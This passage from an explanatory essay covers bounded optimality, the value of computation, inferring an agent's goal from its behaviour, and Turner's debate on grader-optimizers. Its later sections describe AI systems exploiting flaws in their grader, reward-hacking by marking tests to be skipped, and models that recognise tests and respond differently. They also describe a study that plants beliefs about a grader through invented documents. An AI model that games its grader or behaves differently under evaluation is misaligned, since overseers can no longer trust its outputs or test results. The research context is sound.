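| 2-second, then 7-second | 2 s, 9 s | 21% |
| 5-second, then 7-second | 5 s, 12 s | 25% |

In the fourth row, for example, the letter arrives between 2 and 7 seconds half the time, which contributes 0.5 × 20%, and after 7 seconds 30% of the time, which contributes 0.3 × 50%, for a total of 25%. Several lists reach 25% and none does better, so those programs are all bounded-optimal here. The most accurate procedure on its own is not one of them, because it usually runs out of time.

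Russell and Subramanian also simulated a sorter with 40 neural networks to choose from. At the best rate of six letters per minute, the optimal sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

The definition does not include the estimate V. A bounded-optimal program may use an evaluator that is wrong about most positions, or no evaluator at all, as long as no rival program gets better results. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the program, which may or may not contain a representation of it.

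Which program is bounded-optimal therefore depends on the range of tasks, E. If E contains only the position with moves A, B and C, the program "play B" is bounded-optimal and involves no search. If E covers all the games a program might play, one bad move doesn't show that a better program exists, because a change that corrects the move may lose more in other positions.

We can rarely check that a program is bounded-optimal. Russell and Subramanian count 2^(2^26) possible programs for a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, a number with about 20 million digits, and they do not claim to know which is best at chess. The mail sorter is manageable because its programs are only lists of known procedures, and an algorithm can find the best list without trying them all. It is much easier to show that a program is not bounded-optimal. If a new version of a chess engine scores better on the same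 machine against the same range of opponents, the old version was not bounded-optimal.

Someone building such a program has to estimate each procedure's accuracy. If those estimates can be off by up to ε, the list that looks best can be up to 2ε worse than the list that is actually best, by the same argument as for a greedy program with an inexact evaluator.

Russell and Subramanian also define a looser property, asymptotic bounded optimality, which ignores constant factors in speed. Write kM for a machine k times as fast as M, and let X_n(l, M) be the lowest true value that program l achieves on any task of complexity n. Program l has the property if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that, for every rival l′ and every n above n₀,

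X_n(l, kM) ≥ X_n(l′, M).

With this much slack, a single program can handle any deadline. Suppose a designer has a good program for each known deadline of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and runs them one after another. For an unknown deadline of t seconds, one of these programs has a time limit between t and 2t. Running it and all the shorter ones takes less than 4t seconds in total, or less than t on a machine four times as fast. On that faster machine, the sequence therefore does at least as well as a program designed for a deadline of t seconds does on the original machine.

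For a single game like chess, the looser property is too easy to satisfy. If X is the result against best play, a program that searches every line to the end qualifies with k above 10^100. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that the property means little when k is enormous.

### When further search is worth its cost

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) distinguishes two formal approaches to limited resources. One is to find the best member of a restricted class, as in bounded optimality, and the other is to include a penalty for resource use in the objective. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald took the second approach in 1991 with the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines this value as the expected improvement in the decision from doing a computation and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for all the computing involved.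 When no computation has a positive value, the program stops and acts.

In the example of the three moves, A has an estimate of 0.70 and B has 0.58. Suppose the program's model of its own errors gives A an equal chance of being worth 0.50 or 0.90, and treats the estimate for B as exact. A deeper search of A would reveal its true value, and the program would then play A if it is worth 0.90 and B otherwise. The expected result is (0.90 + 0.58)/2 = 0.74, compared with 0.70 for playing A at once, so the search is worth doing if the computation it uses is valued at less than 0.04. A is really worth 0.50, so after the search the program plays B.

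Now suppose the program's error model puts A between 0.65 and 0.75. No result in that range would change the move, so the program calculates that further search has no value, plays A, and loses 0.10. Both programs follow the rule exactly, but the expected improvement is an estimate, and a program that underestimates its errors will stop too soon.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, treat the choice of computations as a decision problem of its own. At each step the program either pays a fixed cost c for another simulation or stops and takes the option with the highest expected value. They prove that the optimal rule uses, on average, at most

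(expected result with perfect information − expected result of acting now)/c

simulations. In the example this is 0.04/c, or 40 simulations at a cost of 0.001 each. Only the average is limited. When successive results keep cancelling each other out, the optimal rule can continue for much longer.

Russell and Wefald's practical shortcut is to assume that the program can do at most one more computation before it acts. This can make it stop too early. Suppose one move has a known winning chance of 0.70, and the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. One simulated win raises the second move's expected value only to 2/3, which can't change the choice, so the program stops. Two wins in a row, which happen a third of the time, would raise it to 3/4, for an average gain of 0.0167. The second simulation is needed only if the first is a win, so the plan takes 1.5 simulations on average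 and is worth starting if the penalty per simulation, c, is below about 0.011. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the program would continue under the shortcut, continuing is also optimal.

They also point out that UCT does not approximate this standard. UCT comes from the theory of slot machines, where every trial of a bad machine loses money. In search, simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so UCT avoids low-rated moves more than it should. Its rule also doesn't determine when to stop. Rules based on the value of computation performed better than UCT's selection rule in one-off choices and in Go.

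Working out the value of a computation also takes computation, and deciding whether that is worthwhile takes more. Choosing computations optimally would usually use up the computation it was meant to save. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, proved that choosing which options to evaluate is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. This holds even if each evaluation takes one step and every option turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1.

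Designers stop the regress by having the program apply a fixed rule that takes little computation, such as Russell and Wefald's shortcut, without reasoning about whether to use it. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that a limited amount of reasoning about what to compute can beat both doing none and solving that problem fully. Bounded optimality supplies the standard for judging whether a particular rule is worth its running time, because it applies to the whole program, whose results already reflect the time spent on the rule.

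The theory usually assumes that computation has no effect outside the machine, which is less realistic for newer systems. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) uses the theory to allocate the effort of AI agents that operate a computer's graphical interface. Such an agent may have to click on something to get information, and the click can change the situation it is trying to assess.

### A mediocre chess program

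Suppose a program plays chess using a corrected version of UCT, with 1,000 simulations per move and Shannon's formula rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its play is legal but mediocre. If the convergence proof covers its exact rule, the program is consistent, because any simulation that reaches the end of the game returns the true result. It would still be consistent if every sign in the formula were reversed, as long as finished games still returned their true results. The reversed program would play to lose on any computing budget it will ever have, so consistency can't be used to distinguish it from a player that is only weak.

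Neither version is likely to be bounded-optimal, since better programs for the same machine almost certainly exist. A more informative measure is each version's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best program in a stated class. The class could be every possible weighting of the terms in Shannon's formula, and a developer could compare weightings by playing matches at equal speed against a fixed set of opponents. If the best weights score 0.55 points per game, the original version 0.50 and the reversed version 0.02, the two versions' regrets are 0.05 and 0.53. This separates them clearly, though a program outside the class might be far stronger than any in it.

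Either version could be right to stop after 1,000 simulations under the value-of-computation standard, depending on its model of its own errors. But the standard does count it as a fault if the program runs all 1,000 simulations when it has only one legal move. Those simulations are wasted, though match results can miss this if the lost time never makes the program lose a game.

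## Can behaviour alone show which objective a search is aimed at?

A program that plays move A when B has the better winning chance could be a poor maximizer of its winning chance or a good maximizer of its heuristic's score. An observer who sees only its moves can't tell which, because both descriptions may fit every move the program would ever make. To choose between them, the observer has to assume something about which goals or mistakes are plausible.

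### A goal for every policy

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. If a policy gives a single action in every situation, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to that action and 0 to every other. The policy maximizes this function. This construction works for a rock, a program that plays the first legal move on a list, and a chess engine.

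McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a version in which the observer also attributes beliefs to the system. Every system with inputs and outputs acts optimally for at least one combination of goal and beliefs, though possibly a trivial one, and usually for many. They don't regard this as a defect. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent, and they regard taking this stance as optional.

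### Splitting a policy into a planner and a goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that allowing for mistakes does not make an agent's goal easier to identify from its behaviour. They define a planner p as a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy, so p includes all of the agent's skill and biases. The observer knows the policy π completely and looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π. Such a pair exists for every R, because p could be the planner that ignores its input and always returns π, so behaviour alone rules out no goal.

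At least three pairs explain the choice of A in the three-move example:

| Goal | Planner | Choice from A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Winning chance, X | Maximizes the goal, but overrates A by 0.20 | A |
| Estimate, V | Maximizes the goal exactly | A |
| Losing, −X | Maximizes the goal exactly | A |

The third pair fits because A happens to have the lowest winning chance. If the observer removes A, the first two pairs predict B and the third predicts C, so one more choice can rule out the third. But the first two pairs predict the same move from any subset of these moves.

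An obvious response is to prefer the simplest pair, measured by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help. Running a planner on its goal produces π, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. Three useless pairs come close to that minimum:

- a planner that ignores its goal, with a goal of zero
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a goal that rewards whatever π does
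- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a goal that penalizes whatever π does

Any pair of goal and planner can also be replaced by the goal with its sign reversed and a planner that reverses it back before doing anything else. The new pair produces the same policy and is almost as simple, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a program that tries to win from one that tries to lose but reverses its goal when planning.

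Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem, because the planner that ignores its goal runs about as fast as π. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, where operations such as reversing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic account of a person's goals and biases would be much longer than the useless pairs. This second argument is qualitative, and it may not apply to a small chess program, for which "search three moves ahead" and "maximize Shannon's formula" are already short. But the useless pairs are about as short, so simplicity still doesn't favour either explanation.

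A poker example shows how the same action can serve opposite goals. Alice has a full house and will lose only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and call because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and call because his confidence suggests that he has the winning cards. Watching her play when she knows Bob's hand would help reveal her goal, but only if we assume that she then acts sensibly.

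Observing an agent in enough different environments can resolve most of the ambiguity about its goals if the agent is known to be optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this may fail when the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is. They conclude that people, who often agree about each other's goals, must share assumptions they did not learn from observation.

### Requiring the behaviour to be more complex than the goal

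Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, disputes this conclusion. Her measure doesn't ask for the simplest pair. It asks whether a simple goal requires complex behaviour. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a prior ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ C(U) + KL(ζ₀‖ζ) + g.

The prior ζ is a probability distribution over environments, and ζ₀ is a standard prior that gives simpler environments more weight. "At least as well" means the average utility under ζ is at least as high. The complexity C is a weighted sum of a description's length, the memory needed to use it and the logarithm of the time needed to use it.

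Suppose the goal has a complexity of 500, the divergence between the priors is 100, and the simplest policy that does as well as π has a complexity of 2,000. Then g is 1,400. If U and ζ are fixed, g is essentially Yudkowsky's measure in bits, applied to policies instead of outcomes.

The formula excludes the contrived utility function, which rewards whatever π does. Because π does at least as well as itself, g can be at most C(π) − C(U). The contrived function must contain a description of π, so C(U) is about equal to C(π), and g is about zero. The formula also excludes the opposite goal, losing, because a π that is good at winning is bad at losing, and very simple policies lose at least as often.

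The divergence term gives weaker protection because it grows when ζ gives too little weight to environments that ζ₀ includes, but not when ζ adds elaborate ones. If ζ gives half its weight to ζ₀ and half to a world that punishes every departure from π, the divergence is at most 1 bit, however long a description of that world would be. An observer can therefore still put much of the policy into the prior. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) presents Kosoy's later measure, which penalizes the joint complexity of the goal and the machine that defines the prior.

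Kosoy's approach can favour X over V even when V predicts the moves better. For example, a program might have a complexity of 10,000, of which a learned evaluator accounts for 8,000, while X, winning, takes only 500 to describe. Ignoring the prior, if V is the goal, g is at most 10,000 − 8,000 = 2,000, because the evaluator counts as part of the goal. If X is the goal, g is 10,000 − 500 = 9,500, provided that no simpler program wins as often. If a program with a complexity of 3,000 is found to win as often, g for X falls to 2,500 or less. If the evaluator's signs are reversed, almost any program wins as often, so g for X is close to zero or lower.

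Kosoy conjectured that a high enough g nearly determines the goal. Suppose a policy has a very high g for two goals, each with its own prior. If the conjecture holds, a perfect maximizer of the second goal would fall short of the best possible result on the first by at most ε, where ε can be as small as desired if g is large enough. The goals could still differ, but mistaking one for the other would do little harm. In the three-move example, a perfect maximizer of V loses 0.10. If that loss were typical and the conjecture true, no policy could have a very high g for both X and V.

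She later wrote that she thought the formal statement was false, though another version might work. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives a second conjecture, about ideal agents whose prior is known. It states that if two utility functions both make such an agent optimal, then near any given history they differ only by a scale factor and a constant. A later note marks this as false too, though other versions might be true. Even a corrected version might not help much with bounded searches, because Kosoy expects that an observer can infer a goal perfectly only in the limit where the policy is optimal.

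### Testing how well a goal predicts the moves

Other researchers compare goals by how well they predict behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' rule to compare two descriptions of a system. A "device" follows a fixed rule from inputs to outputs, with some randomness. An "agent" takes the best action for some goal with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks another action at random. The observer gives the two descriptions equal prior probability and averages over all values of ε.

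If each of T decisions has m possible actions and one best action, and the system takes the best action k times, its moves have a probability under that goal of

1 / [(T + 1) × (T choose k) × (m − 1)^(T − k)].

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a simulated grid with four coloured balloons as the possible goals. A device could react only to the square in front of it and its own last move. Paths that ran in circles or followed walls looked like the work of a device. A path that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still favoured an agent by about 100,000 to 1, because the balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions. A path that changed direction towards a different balloon looked like an agent's only if the method allowed for changes of goal. For part of that path, the method could rule out only one balloon, because the routes to the others had not yet separated.

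The same thing happens with X and V, which recommend the same move in most positions. Suppose an observer watches the program play in 1,000 positions with 30 legal moves each. It always plays the best move under V, which is also the best move under X in all but 10 positions. By the formula, these moves are about 10^38 times as probable if the goal is V as if it is X.

That is only about 126 bits of evidence. If the observer halves a goal's prior probability for every extra bit in its description, which is one option Orseau and colleagues suggest, the observer will favour V only if its description is less than 126 bits longer than X's. If a neural network adds 10 million bits to V's description, the observer would need to see about 77 million moves before favouring V. The observer also has to know the best move under X, which in chess is practical mainly for endings covered by tablebases.

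A more basic weakness is that the comparison tests V only against an agent that aims at X and makes random mistakes, while a search with a faulty evaluator makes the same mistakes repeatedly. The hypothesis that the agent aims at X but ranks moves by V predicts exactly the same moves as the hypothesis that V is the goal. The observed behaviour is therefore evidence only against the hypothesis of random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that methods that assume random mistakes give wrong results when the mistakes are repeated.

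In a companion paper, McGregor and colleagues question whether agents and devices can be told apart in principle, since the method assumes well-defined classes of each. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the observer's prior commitments.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) define a score that doesn't need a set of devices for comparison. For each level of success at a goal, they take the most random policy that reaches it. For a single decision, this policy chooses actions with probabilities proportional to e^(βU), which is Ortega and Braun's formula with equal proposal probabilities. They then find which of these policies best fits the actual choices. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, is the average log probability that this policy gives to those choices, minus the same average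 for random guessing.

For example, suppose a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If it always goes towards the cheese, its score is ln 2, or 0.69. If it does so 80% of the time, its score is 0.19. Multiplying all the utilities by 2 doesn't change the score, because β adjusts to compensate.

In the three-move example, the program scores ln 3, or 1.10, for V. It also scores 1.10 for X, because β can be negative and A is the worst move for winning. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can score as highly for failing at a goal as for achieving it, and suggest putting a minus sign on the score of policies that do worse than random, which changes the score for X to −1.10. If the observer also offers each pair of moves, the program picks A twice and B once, and the totals over all four choices are 3.18 for V and −1.03 for X.

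MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which a program has to get from one corner to another along a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. In the first experiment, they made the program act at random more and more often. Its score for the true reward fell towards zero, and so did the highest score they could find for any reward that a small neural network could represent.

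In the second experiment, the program always acted optimally while the goal region grew from one square in each direction to four. The score for the true reward fell because more policies now did well, so success was weaker evidence that the program was aiming at that reward. The highest score for any reward stayed high because the program always went to the nearest goal squares, and a reward for those squares alone predicted its path better than the true reward did. When two goals are closely correlated, the wrong one can therefore score higher.

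A theorem in the same paper suggests that this would often happen in chess. If decisions can affect a later result only through some intermediate state, they score at least as highly for the best-fitting goal about that state as for any goal about the result. A player's first ten moves affect the result only through the position they lead to (including the record of earlier positions that the rules use), so some preference over those positions explains the moves at least as well as a desire to win does. A high score for V is therefore poor evidence against X, though the theorem doesn't prove that the preference is V.

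The score also depends on what the observer chooses to measure. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some goal about its own actions, which is the trivial answer again. Computing the score requires running other policies in the same environment, so a record of past games is not enough. The published tests are small. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues used only small gridworlds, and the CliffWorld test environment has 40 squares.

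### Being bad at a goal

These methods still tie goal-directedness to success in some way. In *Focus*, Adam Shimi points out that the Go program AlphaGo would consistently lose to its successor, AlphaZero, without seeming any less directed towards winning. Shimi proposes a separate measure, called focus, of how much a system is trying to achieve a goal.

A system's focus on a goal is higher the closer its policy is to the nearest policy that reinforcement learning produces when the reward is 1 in the goal states and 0 elsewhere. Policies from all stages of training count, including early ones. For deterministic policies, the distance can be the number of states in which they act differently. A weak player can therefore have maximal focus on winning if its policy matches one from early in training.

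By this measure, AlphaZero's focus on winning is maximal however many positions it misjudges, because reinforcement learning for winning produced its policy. But it may also have maximal focus on other goals. Unless a minimum amount of training is required, training could start from any policy and stop immediately, so every policy would be in every goal's collection. Shimi tentatively suggested requiring training until every state's value has been updated, but dropped that condition when readers objected.

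Focus also distinguishes poorly between similar goals. A reader described a chain of N states in which a program can either move forward or return to the start. If one program learns to reach state k and another learns to reach state k + 1, their policies differ in about one state, so for a long chain each has almost maximal focus on the other's goal. Shimi replied that behaviour may not distinguish these two goals. Broad goals cause a similar problem, because a program that fetches bananas is also focused on "fetch bananas or win at chess".

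Another reader suggested testing the system in many environments and using its lowest focus across them. In a room with no bananas and a chess position with mate in one, a program aimed only at getting bananas would ignore the mate. Testing in many environments could also expose the reversed version of Shannon's program. Near the end of the game, its search finds real checkmates and plays them, so those positions alone would suggest that it aims to win, but in earlier positions it gives its queen away.

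### Choosing observations that separate close goals

Positions in which X and V rank the same move best barely help to distinguish them. In the earlier example, 1,000 ordinary positions gave only 126 bits of evidence because the best moves differed in just 10 of them. If the observer selects 1,000 positions in which the best moves differ, and the program plays V's choice every time, the evidence rises to about 4,860 bits. That is enough to outweigh a much larger difference in the complexity of the goals.

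It still doesn't separate a program that aims at V from one that aims at X and ranks moves by V. To tell them apart, the observer has to change something that would make the two programs behave differently, such as the search budget. Suppose more time lets the program follow A far enough to discover that A is bad for X. A program that aims at X and was merely mistaken should then switch to B, while one that aims at the original V should keep playing A.

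Someone who prefers the second explanation could answer that the program has a different V at each budget. This would still fit the behaviour, but the description of the goal would get longer with every budget tested, while "win the game" stays the same length. The budget test is therefore most informative when combined with a penalty for complex goals.

The observer also needs to tell whether a program chose a bad move because of a short search or a poor heuristic, and one move may not show which. One commenter on *Focus* described a model that infers goals from partial plans and treats the heuristic and the search budget as separate limits on the planner. Running the program on the same position with several time limits would help, since a longer search should correct a mistake caused by searching too little but may not correct one caused by the heuristic.

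## When estimate and objective diverge, which one is the search trying to maximize?

When a program plays move A over a better move B, its moves alone don't show whether it aims at the objective X and ranks moves badly or aims at the estimate V and ranks them well. Someone who can read the program, or who knows how its designers made it, has more evidence. There are at least four ways to use that evidence, and they can give different answers for the same program.

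One way to answer this question is to find the step in the code that takes a maximum. On this literal reading, the search is trying to maximize the function used in that step, which is V in the example.

According to the limit answer, the search is trying to maximize whichever quantity its choice would maximize with enough computation. That quantity is X if a long enough search switches from A to B, and V if the search settles on A for good.

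Under the correction answer, what the search is trying to maximize depends on how it responds to evidence that V is wrong about an option. Suppose the program learns that A's true winning chance is only 0.50. If it lowers its estimate and plays B, it was using V to find good moves, which suggests that it was trying to maximize X. If it keeps playing A for its high score, and perhaps looks for other moves with the same flaw, it is trying to maximize V.

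According to the origin answer, a search is trying to maximize whatever its designers built or trained its evaluator to track. Shannon gave points for queens and pawns because extra pieces tend to win games, so on this view his program is trying to win.

### Three programs

Suppose a chess program searches six moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and scores the positions it reaches by material, with checkmate above any amount of material. Read literally, it maximizes its material advantage six moves from now, except in lines where the game ends sooner. Whether the six-move limit is part of its goal depends on what the program does with extra time. If it searches deeper, it eventually reaches the end of every line and plays to win. If it still stops at six moves, a faster computer only finds the same move sooner.

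The correction answer is harder to apply here. Suppose the program's bishop has no escape and the opponent will capture it on the sixth move. The program can offer a pawn that the opponent must take at once, which delays the loss of the bishop to the eighth move, beyond the search's limit. The search then shows a loss of one point instead of three, so the program offers the pawn. Chess programmers call this the horizon effect. Nothing in the program represents what happens on the eighth move, although the sacrifice looks like a way to exploit a flaw in V by hiding the bishop's loss from the search. When a later search reaches the loss, the program lowers its estimate for that line, which is a kind of correction. But it doesn't change the formula, so it can make the same mistake in the next game.

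The literal answer, that a search is trying to maximize whatever its code maximizes, fits AlphaZero poorly. During the search, AlphaZero's code picks the move with the highest sum of average estimated value and exploration bonus, and at the end it picks the most visited move. It would be odd to say that AlphaZero is trying to achieve a high visit count. The result of Grill and colleagues gives a more sensible literal reading, in which the search approximately maximizes the network's estimates minus a penalty for departing from the prior. In the limit of many simulations, AlphaZero searches every line to the end and so plays to win against best play, provided that every legal move has a positive prior. MuZero uses the same kind of search but doesn't apply the game's rules inside its tree, so its limit depends on what its networks have learned.

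During training, AlphaZero's developers ran a procedure that compared the network's estimates with the results of finished games and adjusted the network to reduce the difference, which clearly repairs V. After training, the network is fixed, so a search can correct its estimate of a move but not the network itself. That is why the same kind of attack could beat KataGo repeatedly. Whether AlphaZero repairs V therefore depends on whether "the system" includes its training procedure. If it can also include the designer, then even Shannon's formula counts as repairing itself. AlphaZero's V came from training the network to predict the results of games between copies of itself, which is close to the objective of winning in most positions but not all.

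The third program is a best-of-N search in which a language model writes N answers and a fixed reward model scores them. Developers train reward models on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. This search maximizes the reward model's score, both literally and in the limit, because more draws never give it information about X. If someone shows that the winning answer is wrong, the program cannot record this, so it would return the same answer from the same draws. By origin, the objective is what the human raters preferred, or perhaps the quality the developers hoped the raters would recognize.

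| Program | Literal | Limit | Response to correction | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material counter | Material at the leaves | Winning, if depth can grow | Re-rates the move, keeps the formula | Winning |
| AlphaZero | Network's estimates, less a penalty for leaving the prior | Winning | Repairs the network in training, only the move's rating afterwards | Results against itself |
| Best-of-N | Reward model's score | Reward model's score | None | Raters' judgments |

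The literal answer differs from the others for the two chess programs, and the origin answer differs from the others for best-of-N. In best-of-N, only the origin answer connects the search with anything a user might want.

### Where each answer fails

A program that uses Shannon's formula with every sign reversed is a useful test. The limit answer implies that this program is trying to win, although it plays to lose on any realistic budget. The literal answer gets this case right. The origin answer depends on why the signs were reversed. The objective is losing if the designer wanted a program that loses, but it is still winning if the designer made a typing error, in which case the origin answer describes the designer better than the program.

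With learned systems, the origin answer can fail even when nobody has made a typing error. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) recalls two well-known examples. One agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right rather than to seek the coin. A network meant to detect pneumonia learned to recognize which hospital had taken the X-ray. Both systems learned to track something that was correlated, in the training data, with what their developers were training them to track.

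The literal answer depends on a visible maximization step. Someone could record every move the material counter would make in an enormous table, and a program that looked them up would play identically without taking the maximum of anything. A large neural network raises the same difficulty, because any search it performs is encoded in its weights rather than written in a line of code.

Of the four, the correction answer seems closest to what people ordinarily mean by trying. A player who is trying to win stops playing a favourite opening after learning that it loses. The correction answer also handles the reversed formula. If the designer added a training procedure that fitted the weights to real results, it would restore the correct signs, and without one the program would keep losing. But the correction answer doesn't determine what a system is trying to maximize if the system can't learn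 that V is wrong, as with best-of-N. That may be the right result for such a simple program.

### Aiming at the outcome or at the score

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, used the difference between repairing an estimate and exploiting it to argue against a common design for AI systems, in which an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. Turner calls such a system a grader-optimizer if the actor's main or only aim is to raise the grader's score. The argument concerns what motivates the finished system. It doesn't apply to scoring an agent's behaviour to train it, and it doesn't require the agent to tamper with the machine that computes the score.

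Turner imagines a mother who can make her son care either about working hard or about doing what she would rate as working hard. At first, both versions of the boy study. But the boy who cares about ratings plans with a model of his mother's judgment, and the model includes her mistakes. She has a crush on the gym teacher and overrates plans that keep her son near the gym, so he starts to spend time there. If he became vastly more intelligent, he might find a meaningless pattern of scribbles that scores ten million under the model, when good plans score 8 or 9. The boy who cares about working hard has no reason to look for such a pattern.

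A person can use scores to choose a plan without being a grader-optimizer. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with their brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is still trying to have fun. A grader-optimizer's only goal would be to find the plan that sounds most fun, so they would gladly accept one that sounded wonderful even if it turned out to be miserable.

The two aims lead to different decisions about how much to search. In the earlier best-of-N example, where the 1% of options the evaluator scores highest are worthless, more draws raise the winner's score and lower its true value. A system that maximizes the score should draw as many options as it can, while one that maximizes true value and has information about the flaw should draw only one or, better still, reject the overrated options.

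Turner expects intelligent agents that care about outcomes to reason this way about their own planning. An agent that wants diamonds can predict that a search through every possible plan would turn up one that fools its evaluator and produces few diamonds, so it doesn't run that search. Turner sketched a program that generates five changes to its current plan, adopts the first one it predicts will yield more diamonds, and repeats.

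The sketch, which Turner calls preliminary, doesn't avoid the optimizer's curse by itself, because it still selects changes by estimate. Protection has to come from the agent's ability to predict which ways of planning would mislead it, and the sketch doesn't establish how reliable that ability would be.

Turner accepts that an agent of this kind can still make serious mistakes. One reader imagined that the boy who cares about working hard reads some popular neuroscience, asks a friend to operate on his brain to make him more diligent, and dies. Turner agreed that this could happen and that the boy would have overestimated the plan, but pointed out that he was not searching for plans he would overestimate. How much this reduces the risk depends on how rare such errors are. If the evaluator badly overrates one plan in 10,000, an agent that considers 100 ordinary plans has about a 1% chance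 of encountering one, while a grader-optimizer that understands the flaw can search for such a plan directly.

### Replies to Turner

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that Turner was comparing a flawed grader with values that were already correct. Any powerful system will act on plans that some process has selected strongly, and if the criterion is slightly off, the plans may be bad. Just as a grader-optimizer might trick its grader, an agent with instilled values might have the wrong ones. The mother might raise a boy who values difficult work for its own sake and keeps enrolling in harder courses while his grades fall. Likewise, a developer who wanted diamonds might unknowingly reward an agent for a plan that produced pictures of diamonds, and the agent might then come to value pictures and pursue them very effectively.

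Turner replied that values don't have to be exact. A student who cares a bit more about grades and one who cares a bit more about learning will probably both do well at school. A person's liking for candy consists of many habits and impulses, and losing one doesn't end it. A grader-optimizer tolerates less error, because one badly overrated plan is enough to ruin the result if the actor can find it. Shah agreed that an agent doesn't need perfect values, but worried that it could have a wrong value that functions well, like the desire for pictures. Shah also said that a grader needn't be perfect either. It only has to be good enough that this particular actor can't exploit its errors, and it could examine all the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan.

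Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor.

Charles Foster, who shared Turner's preference, argued that one thing has to go right for an agent that values diamonds and two for a grader-optimizer. The first agent's decisions must depend on whether it expects a plan to lead to diamonds. The grader-optimizer's decisions must depend on the grader's score, and the grader must also withstand everything the actor can think of. Shah answered that these requirements are not independent. To instil a value by training, developers must evaluate the agent's plans accurately, or they will reinforce the wrong thing, and if they can evaluate the plans accurately, they already have a robust grader.

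This last step is the weakest part of Shah's case. Training requires accurate scores for the plans a learner tries, whereas a grader-optimizer requires them for any plan the finished system can find. Shah called the argument loose and allowed that an 80% solution might be enough for training while a grader-optimizer needs 99%. Foster agreed that it wasn't obvious which design was better, but still thought valuing the outcome was more promising.

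Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, made a more practical objection. Christiano argued that generating several plans and choosing the best is effective, so people will build systems that do it, and trained agents may learn to do it internally. Refusing to build such systems would help only if something else offered the same benefits, and Christiano knew of no safe substitute. Turner replied that the argument was against making the score itself the goal, not against planning. Designers who do so take on an extra problem they could avoid. An agent with bad values would still be dangerous, and Turner did not claim to have a way to get the benefits of search without the risks.

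Wei Dai, another participant, offered people as a counterexample. They value outcomes the way Turner recommends, yet they invent cults and destructive ideologies, sometimes while sincerely trying to answer hard questions. An AI system as capable as a whole society might have to search as widely as one, and would then meet such ideas as often. Turner pointed out that many of these ideas spread because other people are trying to persuade, but accepted the history of religions as evidence that dangerous thoughts are more common than Turner had assumed. How often ordinary thinking produces badly overrated plans is probably the most important empirical question in the dispute. Not seeking out such plans is a great advantage if they are rare, but a capable agent will find them anyway if they are common.

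Much of the disagreement between Turner and Shah arises because they judge errors by different standards. Let X be what the developer wants, as before, and let W be what the agent wants. An agent that repairs V does so to estimate W better. The agent that values pictures of diamonds will drop a plan if it learns that the plan yields fewer pictures than expected, but not if it learns that the pictures aren't diamonds. Turner distinguishes aiming at W from aiming at V, and this distinction holds despite Shah's objection. But it doesn't show how far W is from X, which is what Shah was asking about. An observer who uses the correction answer therefore has to specify which kind of error the agent learns about.

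### Separating the grader's preferences from everyone else's

Turner expected that developers would not in practice get grader-optimizers from training. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, looked for a related property called reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the full account of their study, defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training or testing.

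Reward-seeking differs from reward-hacking, which means getting reward by a trick, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped. A model could learn that trick as a habit without any notion of a grader, and a reward-seeker may behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour. Its outputs then match those of a model that pursues its developers' goals, so the researchers had to make the two aims conflict to tell the models apart.

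They did this by changing what the model believed. They continued its training on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, style guides and internal memos, which described a world where the grader prefers one way of writing code. The documents covered only what the grader rewards and never showed a model complying, so that the model had no example to imitate. They did not state the grader's preferences in the prompt because models sometimes recognize such a statement as a test and respond to being tested.

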